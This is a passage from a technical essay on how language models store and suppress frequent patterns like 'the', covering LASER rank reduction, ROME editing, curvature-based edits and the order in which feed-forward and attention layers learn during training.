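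They then used an editing method called ROME, which makes a rank-one change to a single U_out so that the model gives a chosen false answer. An edit might make GPT-J place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

Tracing results barely helped predict where an edit would succeed. At layer 6, their correlation with edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. If editing worked by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest instead that a change in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others.

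By the same logic, suppressing "the" in the last block doesn't show that the last block stored it. LASER is better evidence than a ROME edit, because truncation only removes content whereas ROME writes something new, and an answer that disappears on removal must have depended on what was there. Hase and colleagues also tested erasing facts, and tracing was still almost useless for predicting success, but those edits could also write new content. Even so, showing that an answer depended on the removed component doesn't show that the component stored it.

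In a small experiment in *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) trained an image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, so training could store nothing there. It reached 46% accuracy, against 53.5% for an ordinary version. They then removed singular values adding up to 80% of the total in those two layers of both networks. The ordinary network still scored 50%, but the frozen one fell to random guessing because its later layers had learned to use the random signal, even though the removed components had no learned content. Removing a component can therefore have a large effect because of how other layers use it.

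### Controls that would separate the readings

Four inexpensive controls would help to separate stored errors from a layer that is merely too strong.

| Control | If small components store the errors | If the layer is only too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the layer's whole output to its size after truncation | Little gain | About the same gain as LASER |
| Keep 40 random directions, scaled to the same output size | Little gain | Some gain, if the original output is not essential |
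| Delete the layer and compare its answers with those from the small components alone | Often different wrong answers | Mostly the same wrong answers |
| Measure what each component adds to the right answer's lead in the intact model | Harm concentrated in small components | Harm spread over large and small ones |

Sharma and colleagues don't report results for a rescaled layer or for random directions. They suggest rescaling the logits for ordinary text, which would be a useful check on the loss results but can't change which answer scores highest.

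For U_out, the measurement in the last row follows directly from the SVD. If a is the vector of neuron activations, component i adds σᵢ(vᵢ · a)uᵢ to the stream. Its effect on the right answer's lead over a wrong one is

σᵢ (vᵢ · a) (w_right − w_wrong) · uᵢ

apart from the final rescaling. For U_in one would have to compare φ(Kx + Rx) with φ(Kx) in the running model.

### What small singular values hold

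The main part of the paper by Staats and colleagues asks which singular components training has changed at all. They compared BERT, the 410-million-parameter Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the distribution of singular values in a large matrix of independent random numbers. For an m × n matrix whose entries have standard deviation s, with m the smaller side, the values lie between

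s√n (1 − √(m/n)) and s√n (1 + √(m/n))

A feed-forward matrix is usually four times as long as it is wide, so the limits are 0.5 and 1.5 times s√n, and an untrained matrix has no singular values near zero. If a trained matrix has values well below the lower limit, training has probably pushed them down, so a very small singular value can be as much a sign of learning as a very large one.

Staats and colleagues found such values in the feed-forward matrices of BERT and Pythia and in two of the three in Llama. They then compared the input directions vᵢ of these components with the directions in which the layer's inputs vary most. For U_in in block 10 of BERT, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for both the largest and smallest singular values, while the best match between random directions in 768 dimensions would be around 0.12. A small singular value in a direction where inputs vary a lot may mean that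 the layer has learned to respond weakly to that direction, which is different from storing a wrong answer.

One test of whether the components matter was to remove one tenth of the singular values at a time from all of Pythia's matrices of one type. In U_in and U_out, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle. This agrees with LASER's small rise in perplexity and is evidence against treating the smallest singular values as noise. But LASER's best cut on CounterFact also removes about 90% of the *largest* tenth, so the errors could depend on components anywhere in the range it removes.

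In Pythia's block 10, large singular components aligned with the inputs within the first 1,000 updates, while the smallest ones did so only later in training. Under one explanation of LASER, the small components store common patterns that the model learned first, so one might expect them to align first. The timing counts against this explanation but doesn't refute it, because alignment with inputs doesn't measure which words a component promotes.

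Staats and colleagues propose their own way to reconcile their results with LASER's, based on experiments with BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values and then fine-tuned the model, accuracy stayed within the error bars. When they fine-tuned first and removed the values afterwards, accuracy fell sharply. They infer that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning, and that LASER may improve scores by removing some of the effects of alignment training.

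I don't think the comparison supports that much.

Fine-tuning could repair the damage only in the model that had lost components beforehand. Pythia, which had not been fine-tuned, also needed its smallest components. GPT-J, which gained most from LASER, is a pretrained model with no alignment training to remove.

### Sorting components by curvature

Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts on a direction, whether or not any real input lies along it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sort components by their importance to the loss instead. Curvature is the rate at which the loss bends upwards as the weights move in some direction. They estimate it from two averages over about 20 million tokens:

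A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]

where a is an input to the matrix and g the error signal at its output. If vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, and uᵢ one of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, the component uᵢvⱼᵀ has an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature and deletes the rest. A direction that many texts use gets a high average, while one that matters only for a single memorized passage gets a low one.

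Merullo and colleagues edited two feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Verbatim recitation of memorized training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Truncating singular values, with settings tuned for the purpose, reduced it to 3.0%. The first edit raised perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8, and truncation raised it to 22.5. These increases add about 0.18 and 0.17 to the loss per token, much more than the 0.04 that LASER added on GPT-J.

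The results on facts conflict with LASER's. After the curvature edit, accuracy on two tests of factual recall fell from 78.0% to 64.8% (TriviaQA) and from 80.7% to 59.8% (PopQA). Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of fact. For the chief executives of companies, it fell by 78% of its original value, while for some common relations it hardly changed. The ranking by frequency is approximate and comes from an earlier OLMo model. In GPT-J, by contrast, LASER helped most with rare facts.

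The two findings can both be true. Merullo and colleagues report these fact tests for the curvature edit but not for the SVD edit, so the results may differ because the edits removed different components. Another possible reason is that OLMo got most answers right before the edit, whereas GPT-J got 13% right and often answered "the". Removing part of a layer can help if that part was blocking the right answer, but can only do harm if nothing was blocking it. On this account, the late layers hold some useful facts as well as whatever interferes with others.

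The edit also made arithmetic worse, which suggests that it removes more than errors. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Some logic tasks improved slightly, with accuracy on Boolean expressions rising from 76.4% to 81.2%, but the average over the 27 tasks in that benchmark fell by 2.4 points.

Small singular values also don't correspond consistently to memorized text. In OLMo's last layer, memorized text activated the top tenth of singular directions 26% more strongly than other text did. Sorting directions by curvature gave a more orderly pattern. At layer 22, memorized text activated the bottom half 23% more strongly, while other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly.

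### Errors planted on purpose

The closest thing to a direct test of stored errors in this work uses images. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet after giving 10% of the training images random labels. The model can fit those labels only by memorizing them, so its weights must store errors. They then edited the feed-forward layers in the first and last of the model's 12 blocks. The table shows the results in percent.

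| | Intact | SVD edit | Curvature edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images: gives the planted wrong label | 81.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Mislabelled images: gives the true label | 10.5 | 58.9 | 66.5 |
| New images: gives the right label | 67.0 | 67.8 | 71.7 |

The SVD edit kept only 5% of the components in the chosen matrices. It removed nearly all the planted errors, and in most cases the model then gave the true label. After the curvature edit, the model classified the mislabelled images almost as well as images it had never seen. So a transformer can memorize a wrong answer and still compute the right one, and deleting weak components can make it output the right one. Sharma and colleagues proposed this mechanism for GPT-J.

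This doesn't show that the planted errors were in the deleted components alone. A memorized label may depend on many components at once and be lost when any large group of them is missing. Deleting random directions would be a useful control here as well. The planted errors also differ in kind from GPT-J's. Each random label belongs to one image and follows no pattern, while "the" is a good guess after thousands of different phrases. A closer test for language models would plant false answers in the training text, some rare and some frequent, and measure which components make those answers more likely in the intact model.

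## Frequent patterns and why they are learned first

Gradient descent learns a pattern faster the more often it occurs in the training text. This could explain why a model still produces "the" when it has also learned the right answer. But "frequent" can mean several things, and LASER has different consequences for each.

### Three kinds of frequent pattern

A pattern consists of a condition on the preceding text, A, and a next token, k. Its frequency is the share of positions in the training text where A holds and k comes next:

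P(A, k) = P(A) · P(k | A)

P(A) is how often the condition comes up, and P(k | A) is how reliably k follows. Three kinds of condition matter here:

- **No condition.** "The" is common everywhere, so a model that ignores the context should still give it a high probability. This is a unigram pattern.
- **One particular last token.** "The" often follows "in". This is a bigram pattern.
- **A subject and a relation.** "Spain" often follows a phrase that says where Madrid is. A fact like this can be frequent compared with other facts and still be far rarer than "in the".

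A pattern can be reliable without being frequent. "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but "Barack" is a rare word. Chen and colleagues count both "in the" and "Barack Obama" as distributional associations, because their definition only requires that the prediction depend on the last token.

Chen and colleagues chose this limit to simplify the analysis. They note that the definition could be extended to n-grams, sequences of n tokens, because the vector at the last position can also carry information about earlier tokens. That extension would make it hard to distinguish a frequent phrase from a fact. For example, a model could learn the five-word sentence "Madrid is located in Spain" as a 5-gram. They concede that factual recall could be seen as a distributional association, but they count it as reasoning because the model has to combine the subject with the relation.

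### The Madrid prompt

After "Madrid is located in", the word "the" is a correct continuation. It is also a common word and often follows "in", and any of these facts could contribute to its high probability.

The model completes the longer prompt "Madrid is located in the country of" with "Spain", even though "the" also follows "of" very often. It can therefore override a strong bigram when the context makes "the" unlikely. Its preference for "the" after "located in" probably depends on more than the last word.

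The table shows the probabilities that Chen and colleagues report for Pythia-1B before and after LASER. The last column, calculated from those probabilities, shows how far each logit moved relative to that of "northern", since the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

| Next token | Full model | After LASER | Logit change relative to "northern" |
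|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 | −3.7 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 | −4.3 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 | −0.1 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 | +0.6 |

Truncation lowered the logits of both articles by about four and changed those of the other three words much less. On this prompt, then, the removed components mainly favoured "the" and "a". One prompt can't show whether they do so everywhere, only after "in", or only where a description of a place might follow. Repeating the comparison on prompts with other endings would help distinguish these possibilities.

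### Why the common word gets a head start

One training step on a linear layer adds η(y − p)xᵀ to its matrix, where x is the input, y the target and p the predicted probabilities. Averaged over the training text, the row for token k moves in the direction

E[(yₖ − pₖ) x]

Before training, every pₖ is roughly 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. If each input is split into the average input μ and a deviation δ, the direction becomes

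(P(k) − 1/V) μ + E[(yₖ − P(k)) δ]

The first term depends only on how common the token is, and it acts along μ, which all inputs share. It is large for "the" because every occurrence pushes in the same direction. The second term is the covariance between the token and whatever distinguishes one input from another. The first term is close to zero for "Spain", so the model has to rely on the second, which builds up from the few texts where "Spain" came next.

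As a small example, suppose the training text consists of prompts of the form "X is located in" for ten equally common cities, each in a different country. The next word is "the" half the time and the city's country the other half. The vocabulary is "the" plus the ten countries, so every word starts with a probability of 1/11, or 0.091. The input is the sum of a vector for "in" and a vector for the city. The vectors for "in" and the ten cities all have length one and are at right angles to each other.

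The average first step, with a learning rate of 1, changes two of the rows as follows:

```
                 along "in"              along "Madrid"
row for "the"    0.5  - 0.091 =  0.409   0.1 x (0.5 - 0.091) = 0.041
row for "Spain"  0.05 - 0.091 = -0.041   0.1 x (0.5 - 0.091) = 0.041
```

In the training text, "the" and "Spain" are equally likely after the Madrid prompt, but the logit of "the" rises by 0.45 while that of "Spain" doesn't change. The city raises the logit of "Spain", and "in" lowers it by the same amount, because "Spain" follows "in" only 5% of the time, less than its initial predicted probability of about 9% (one in eleven).

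Continuing with gradient descent gives approximately these probabilities on the Madrid prompt:

| Step | "the" | "Spain" | Nine other countries together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

"The" reaches 90% of its final probability in 8 steps, while "Spain" needs more than 200, because every prompt trains the link from "in" to "the" but only one in ten trains the link from "Madrid" to "Spain". If a city came up a tenth as often, its country would take roughly ten times as long to learn. This fits with what Sharma and colleagues found, that LASER helps most with rare facts, since the answers to those are the most likely to still be less probable than "the" when training stops.

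Unlike in the example, input vectors in real training overlap, and common optimizers rescale the gradient, which can narrow the gap between frequent and rare patterns. The example also has only one matrix. Chen and colleagues prove a related result about the first training step in a model with both attention and a linear feed-forward layer.

### From word frequencies to longer contexts

Learning common words first seems to be a special case of a more general tendency. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that networks trained to classify images first use simple statistics of the input, such as the mean and covariance of its values, and only later use more complicated ones.

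Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) extended this to text in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They represent each token as a vector with a single 1 and join the vectors of a sequence together. The mean of these joined vectors gives the frequency of each token, and the average product of two entries gives the frequency of a pair of tokens. They prove that every such average, or moment, is an n-gram frequency. Learning the mean before the covariance in images therefore corresponds to learning unigrams before bigrams in text.

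Belrose and colleagues also offer an intuition, though not a proof, for expecting this order. The average loss can be written as a Taylor series around the average input, where the nth-order term contains the nth-order moments and is divided by n factorial. Higher moments are no larger than lower ones here, because "in the" can't occur more often than "the". The early terms should then dominate at first, if the higher derivatives of the loss are reasonably small before training.

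To test the idea on language models, they generated artificial text and measured how well Pythia predicted it at different points in training. One kind of text matched the word frequencies of real text but had no other structure, and another matched the frequencies of adjacent word pairs. The loss on both fell steeply to a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for the text with only word frequencies. Both losses then rose until about step 1,024, presumably because the model's predictions had come to depend on structure that the artificial text doesn't have.

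Later in training, the loss fell again for a different reason. Pythia's predictions now improved over the course of an artificial sequence, which suggests that it was picking up the statistics from the sequence itself. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, this happened for the pair-based text only after step 8,000.

### The same order on real text

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, measured when models learn individual words. They trained GPT-2, BERT and two recurrent networks, and tracked the surprisal of 611 words that young children commonly learn. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a word where it occurs in the text. They counted a word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from chance level to the lowest value it reached.

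The models learned frequent words such as "a", "the" and "to" first, and rarer words such as "giraffe", "popsicle" and "zebra" were among the last. The logarithm of a word's frequency explained between 91% and 94% of the variation in when the models learned it, compared with 1% for children.

Predictions of rare words could even get worse at first. The surprisal of "lollipop" started at chance level, then rose as the model moved towards predicting words by their overall frequency. "Spain" briefly loses probability in the ten-city example for the same reason.

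The predictions of all four models first approached the unigram distribution, then moved away from it towards the bigram distribution, and later moved away from that too. Since the predictions moved away from word frequencies after approaching them, the models must have relied on these frequencies too much for a while. The initial approach alone would not show this, because any decent predictor gives common words a high probability.

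Chang and Bergen write that BERT and GPT-2 have no architectural reason to prefer bigrams, because both start with random position vectors and have to learn which tokens are adjacent. This is convincing for BERT, which fills in a masked word from the words around it, but less convincing for GPT-2, which predicts the next token at the current token's position. GPT-2 can therefore produce bigram predictions without any information about position, using the direct route from embedding to unembedding that Elhage and colleagues describe.

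*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023), a follow-up with five training runs of a GPT-2-sized model, describes how these phases appear in generated text. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the output tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". The predictions were most similar to those of a unigram model around that point, and their similarity to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models then peaked in that order. The models were also less likely to forget more frequent tokens later.

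*Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports a related pattern for individual words, in which a word's learning curve tends to level off for a while at about the surprisal that matches the word's overall frequency, and then improve again.

The order in which models learn words depends partly on what counts as learning one. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) compares several measures, and function words are learned early on most of them. On one measure, however, "the" is among the last ten words learned. This would make sense if that measure penalizes predicting a word where it doesn't belong. A model that always predicts "the" gives it a high probability wherever it is correct, but still has to learn where it doesn't belong. Learning where a word is wrong is more relevant to the errors that LASER corrects.

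### Other architectures and larger models

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is the largest of these studies, covering 1,418 model checkpoints. It compares transformers of 14 million to 12 billion parameters with two other types of network, Mamba and RWKV. To compare the architectures, Michaelov and colleagues trained small models of all three types on the same text in the same order. In every case, similarity to n-grams peaked earlier for smaller n. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of the three types had a correlation of at least 0.93.

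They also found that three simple quantities explain up to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities for words: how common a word is, its n-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to the context. The test sentences contain no capitalized word after the first, so they leave out predictions like "Spain" after "Madrid is located in". The result therefore doesn't mean that 98% of what a model has learned is simple statistics.

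As training went on, larger models moved further away from the predictions of short n-grams than smaller models did. This seems to conflict with Belrose and colleagues' suggestion that larger models are better at retaining early n-gram features, but both can be true. A larger model may still be able to produce bigram predictions when they fit the text, as in artificial bigram text, but rely on them less in ordinary sentences. If so, early patterns can stay in the weights long after the model has learned better ways to predict text.

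### Pythia on prepositions, names and Madrid

Chen and colleagues tested Pythia models at different points in training, on tasks closer to those where LASER helps. They first gave three models 30 prepositions on their own and 40 sentences ending in a preposition. "The" became one of the top predictions around training step 10. They interpret this as the models learning the pattern of a preposition followed by "the".

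Step 10 is probably too early for Pythia to have learned a bigram. In the artificial-text results, its fit to plain word frequencies was still improving until at least step 64, so at step 10 it may have predicted "the" after almost anything. Chen and colleagues describe the test only for prepositions. A control with words that "the" rarely follows, such as "my", would show whether the model had already learned a bigram.

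The second task is indirect object identification, where the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". The expected answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Chen and colleagues changed the usual "the store" to "a store" to keep "the" out of the prompt. "The" would again be a grammatical next word, since John could have given the drink to the shopkeeper. GPT-2 ranks "Mary" first, followed by "them", "the" and "John".

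On 100 sentences of this kind, Pythia-1B went through these stages:

| Training step | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | All tokens have similar logits |
| 10 to 1,000 | "The" comes first, and the two names are about equally likely |
| From about 500 | The right name starts to rise |
| After 2,000 | The right name begins to beat both the other name and "the" |

LASER also helps only in the last stage. This would be expected if truncation removes what competes with an answer the model already computes, because the model hardly computed such an answer before step 2,000.

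At step 14,000, truncation raised the ratio of the right name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3, a gain of about 1.7 logits. For the Madrid prompt, it raised the ratio of "Spain" to "the" from 0.16 to 11.3, a gain of about 4.3 logits. The full model already preferred the right name on average, but on the Madrid prompt it preferred "the" to "Spain" until LASER was applied.

Both cuts were in U_in, but the one for names was in the 11th of 16 layers and the one for Madrid was in the 16th. If both removed the same habit of predicting "the", that habit isn't confined to a single layer.

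The ratios for Madrid match the probabilities in the earlier table almost exactly, so both probably come from the same checkpoint. Pythia's full training lasts 143,000 steps, so that checkpoint would be only a tenth of the way through. The effect also appears in fully trained models. When Chen and colleagues truncated the final versions of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B on the name task, "the" again lost probability while the probability of the right name stayed high. Sharma and colleagues had found the same effect in the fully trained GPT-J.

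Step counts can't be compared directly between these studies because one training step processes about 2 million tokens for Pythia and about 33,000 for the models of Chang and colleagues. Pythia had trained on about 21 million tokens by step 10, while the models of Chang and colleagues had trained on 33 million by step 1,000.

### Early learning and location in the weights

These results all come from the models' outputs, so none of them shows which weights hold the early patterns. The outputs also develop in much the same order in networks with very different architectures. Mamba, for instance, has neither attention nor separate feed-forward layers, yet like a transformer it learns unigrams first, then bigrams, then longer contexts. The order therefore can't depend on how a transformer divides computation between attention and feed-forward layers.

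The most direct attempt to locate bigrams points to early layers rather than later ones. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) describes small subsets of a transformer's parameters that reproduce bigram predictions by themselves. At every checkpoint, the first feed-forward layer contained more of these parameters than any other layer. But this was already true of the randomly initialized network, so the result may partly reflect where a transformer can most easily compute bigrams, rather than where training stored them.

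Removing these parameters from a fully trained model severely damaged its performance, whereas LASER's cut in the last layer of GPT-J raised perplexity only slightly. The models and methods differ, but the comparison suggests that the late components are not a model's main source of bigram predictions. They may make common words more likely, adding to what earlier layers provide.

In the ten-city example, the order of learning does not affect the final predictions, because the loss of a single linear layer is convex. Gradient descent has no separate valleys to get stuck in, and "the" and "Spain" both end up with a probability of one half. In the Pythia layer that Staats and colleagues followed, the largest singular components aligned with the inputs first, so learning something early does not imply that it ends up in the small ones.

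The order of learning can matter more in a network with several layers, because all the layers learn from the same prediction error. Once one layer has raised the probability of "the" after "in" to match its frequency in the training data, the average error for that pattern is close to zero, and the other layers receive little gradient to learn it. A frequent pattern would then end up mostly in whichever part of the network learns it fastest.

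## Why feed-forward layers take up frequent patterns before attention does

Chen and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers store frequent patterns because they learn them before attention does. They trained a small transformer on an artificial task to show this, and proved two theorems about a simpler model to explain it. The theorems give a good reason why the feed-forward layer learns these patterns first, but it is probably not the reason Chen and colleagues emphasize.

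### The noisy recall task

The vocabulary has N ordinary tokens and one generic token, which stands for a word like "the". One ordinary token is the trigger, which stands for a word like "in". Each sequence has its own answer, drawn at random from the ordinary tokens. After the trigger, the next token is the answer with probability 1 − α and the generic token with probability α. After any other token, the next token follows fixed bigram statistics. Every sequence ends with the trigger, and the model must predict the next token.

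With Q as the trigger and K as the answer, a sequence might look like this:

```
b  Q  K  f  a  Q  the  m  Q  K  c  Q  ->  K (probability 1 - α) or "the" (probability α)
```

To predict K, the model has to find what followed Q earlier in the same sequence. Transformers usually do this with an induction head, a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. The first head marks each position with the token before it. The second finds positions marked with the current token and copies the tokens at those positions.

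Predicting "the" doesn't require this search. It doesn't even require recognizing that the last token is Q, because the loss counts only the final prediction, which always follows Q. A constant bias toward "the" would work equally well, so the task can't distinguish a model that has learned to predict "the" after "in" from one that has learned to predict it everywhere.

The task is a variant of one by Bietti and colleagues. In their version, the answer always follows the trigger and there is no generic token. Their two-layer transformer predicted repeated answers with over 99% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model. In a simplified version, the model learned the fixed bigrams first and the induction head later. Bietti and colleagues thought it plausible that the feed-forward layer learned the bigrams. The generic token makes it possible to check this by removing that layer.

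### What the trained model stores where

Chen and colleagues used 65 ordinary tokens, with character-level bigram statistics from Shakespeare's plays. They trained a two-layer transformer at α = 0.5 on batches of 512 sequences, each 256 tokens long. The model learned to give the generic token a probability of about 0.5, matching the training data.

They then removed the second feed-forward layer and tested the model on sequences generated with α = 0. The model gave the right answer a probability of about 0.98, although its training had rewarded only 0.5. The rest of the network had therefore computed the answer almost perfectly, and the feed-forward layer had added the competing prediction.

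That addition must be large. If the remaining probability of 0.02 is spread evenly over the other 65 tokens, the answer's logit is about 8 higher than each of theirs. The feed-forward layer has to raise the generic token's logit by about 8 relative to the answer's to make the two equally likely.

Chen and colleagues also fed token embeddings directly into the second feed-forward layer and measured the resulting logits. The GPT-J experiments include no such measurement. When the input was the trigger, the generic token's margin (its logit minus the largest logit among the other tokens) rose within the first few training steps. In the trained model, the layer favoured the generic token for every input token, not just the trigger. The layer had learned something closer to a constant preference than to a bigram, which fits a task where every scored prediction follows the same token.

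The second attention layer instead attended to the answers that followed earlier triggers and skipped the generic tokens that followed other triggers. To see whether the noise had caused this, Chen and colleagues first trained a model without any generic tokens. It attended to whatever followed the trigger, but after further training with noise, it attended only to the answers. This is useful evidence because the test with α = 0 has no generic tokens after the trigger, so it can't show whether attention avoids them.

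A harder task gave a similar result for the feed-forward layers. In this task, two earlier triggers are followed by a distractor and one by the answer, so the model has to choose the token that occurs once, as with Mary and John. Chen and colleagues trained models with three to seven layers using plain stochastic gradient descent and found that removing the last feed-forward layer improved all of them. With Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradient for each weight, truncating that layer's U_in to ρ = 0.01 helped the three-layer and four-layer models, but the five-layer model failed to converge.

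In the remaining experiment, which used ordinary bigrams, Chen and colleagues split a fixed number of parameters between feed-forward and attention layers in different proportions and trained each model for 100 steps at its best learning rate. Models with fewer feed-forward parameters predicted the bigrams worse. This test is closer to real text than the one with a single trigger because the correct prediction changes with the last token.

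### One step from zero

The theorems concern a model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, W_F, side by side. Each position's input contains separate vectors for the current and previous tokens, so the model doesn't need to learn the first half of the induction head. All these vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. Every token other than the trigger is followed by an ordinary token chosen uniformly at random.

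All trainable matrices start at zero, so every token initially has a predicted probability of 1/(N + 1), and attention gives equal weight to all T positions. Changing the attention weights has no effect while the value matrix, W_V, outputs zero, so the matrix that determines them has no gradient yet. The first training step therefore changes only W_F and W_V.

The feed-forward layer's input at the final position is the trigger's vector e in every training sequence. (The previous token's vector also contributes, but it varies so much that its effect is negligible.) A gradient step therefore adds η_f E[y − p]eᵀ in the layer's output, where η_f is the learning rate. When the trigger comes up again, the logits are

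```
generic token:        η_f × (α - 1/(N+1))
each ordinary token:  η_f × ((1-α)/N - 1/(N+1))
margin:               η_f × (α - (1-α)/N), or about η_f × α
```

The value matrix instead receives the average of the vectors at all T positions. Call this average c. Whether the final token is generic is a random draw that doesn't depend on the context, so for the generic token the step stores the average of c over all training sequences, multiplied by η_v(α − 1/(N + 1)). On a new sequence with average c′, the generic token's logit is

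η_v (α − 1/(N + 1)) (E[c] · c′)

E[c] gives each ordinary token a weight of about 1/N. The weights in c′ add up to one, so the dot product is about 1/N as well, and the margin is about η_v α/N. Theorem 1 states this more exactly as η_v(α(1 − s) + α²s)/N, where s is the share of generic tokens in the new sequence. (The proof leaves out the vectors for previous tokens, which would roughly double the attention margin.)

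The feed-forward layer benefits from receiving the same vector every time, while attention receives a mixture whose content mostly changes from one sequence to the next. The mixtures share only a vector of length about 1/√N. This short length reduces the logit once when training writes the vector into the matrix and again when the matrix acts on a new context, which together give the factor 1/N.

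The disadvantage comes from averaging over the context and isn't a general weakness of attention. In a context of ten tokens, the final trigger makes up a tenth of every average. With N = 1,000, this raises the overlap between two contexts from 0.001 to about 0.011 and shrinks the gap from a factor of 1,000 to about 90. If attention used only the current position, the gap would disappear.

With N = 1,000, T = 256, α = 0.5 and both learning rates set to 1, one step on average data gives a feed-forward margin of 0.4995 and an attention margin of about 0.0005. Both are far below the lead of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 logits that the generic token needs over each ordinary token to reach a probability of one half.

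Repeating the feed-forward update gives a probability of 0.46 after 20 steps. By then the feed-forward layer has contributed about 6.8 logits and attention about 0.007. This ratio stays constant while attention gives all positions equal weight, because the same error drives the updates to both matrices. When the error for the generic token is close to zero, nearly all of the pattern is in the feed-forward layer.

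### Whether sampling noise is the cause

A learning rate N times as high would compensate for attention's small gradient, but Chen and colleagues argue that it would also amplify sampling noise, the random difference between the gradient of one batch and the average over all data. They call this noise a key factor in the division between the two types of layer. According to their theorem, attention can learn the generic token reliably once the batch size is of order N, while the feed-forward layer needs a batch size that grows only with the logarithm of N.

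Their own means and variances don't support this explanation well. The following calculation uses those figures but isn't in their paper. Consider the link in W_V from one ordinary context token to the generic token. Each training example changes it by α/N on average, with a variance of

α/(TN) + α(1 − α)/N²

Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives the number of examples at which the standard error is as large as the signal:

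N/(αT) + (1 − α)/α

For N = 1,000, T = 256 and α = 0.5, this is 7.8 + 1, or about 9 examples. With a batch of 512, about half of N, the signal from even a single link is 7.6 standard errors from zero.

The requirement of order N comes from a different part of the proof. Chen and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which limits the random error by adding two terms. One depends on the variance. The other depends on the range, which is the furthest that a single example could possibly be from the mean. With 95% confidence that the bounds hold for all links at once, their lemmas give these values for a batch of 512:

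| Layer | Average signal | Variance term | Range term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Attention, one link | 0.0005 | 0.00055 | 0.14 |

For attention, the range term is over 250 times the signal. Reducing it to the size of the signal would take about 140,000 examples, while the variance term would need only about 620. The range is so large because it includes contexts that repeat one ordinary token at every position before the final trigger. In the theorem's data, a given token does this with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁶⁵. The inequality gives a valid upper limit on the error, but the actual error could be much smaller.

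The generic token's total logit is even less noisy than the individual links, because attention averages over 256 positions and most of their separate errors cancel. For this logit, the variance divided by the squared mean is about

N/(αT²) + (1 − α)/α

or 1.03 in the example, compared with 1.00 for the feed-forward layer. At a batch size of 512, both logits are more than 22 standard errors from zero. If attention had a learning rate 1,000 times as high, it would learn the generic token in one step almost as reliably as the feed-forward layer does.

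The feed-forward layer therefore takes up frequent patterns first mainly because its average gradient is larger, provided both layers use similar learning rates. The two-layer experiment fits this explanation. With N = 65, the formula for a single link gives only 1.5 examples, so sampling noise can hardly matter in batches of 512, yet the feed-forward layer still took up the generic token.

The size of the gap therefore depends on the optimizer. An optimizer that rescales the whole gradient matrix to a standard size would correct for the vector being short when it is written into the weight matrix, but not when the matrix is later applied to a short vector. The remaining gap would be about √N, or 32 in the example.

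Sampling noise matters much more for learning the right answer. Each answer appears slightly more often in its own sequences than in others, and attention has to learn from this small difference. In the example, the signal for copying one token is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per example. Given the variance, it takes on the order of 100,000 examples, or about 200 batches, for that signal to equal the noise. Noise may therefore help explain why in-context recall develops late, but it does little to explain why the feed-forward layer learns the generic token.

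### How attention comes to avoid the generic token

In Theorem 2, the feed-forward layer already predicts the generic token with the right probability, α. Because that token is equally likely to come next in every context, its average error is then zero in each one, which leaves no average error for the value matrix to correct.

The ordinary tokens still have errors that depend on the context. When the answer is K, K also follows the triggers, so it makes up about (2 − α)/N of the context, compared with 1/N in other sequences. The value matrix therefore learns to raise each ordinary token's logit when that token is in the context, but it learns no such copying link for the generic token.

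Now that the value matrix outputs something useful, the attention weights start to affect the prediction. Putting more weight on an answer that follows a trigger raises the correct logit, but putting more on a generic token in the same place doesn't, because its value vector carries almost no information about the answer. The gradient therefore shifts attention towards positions after the trigger and, among those, towards the ones that hold the answer rather than the generic token.

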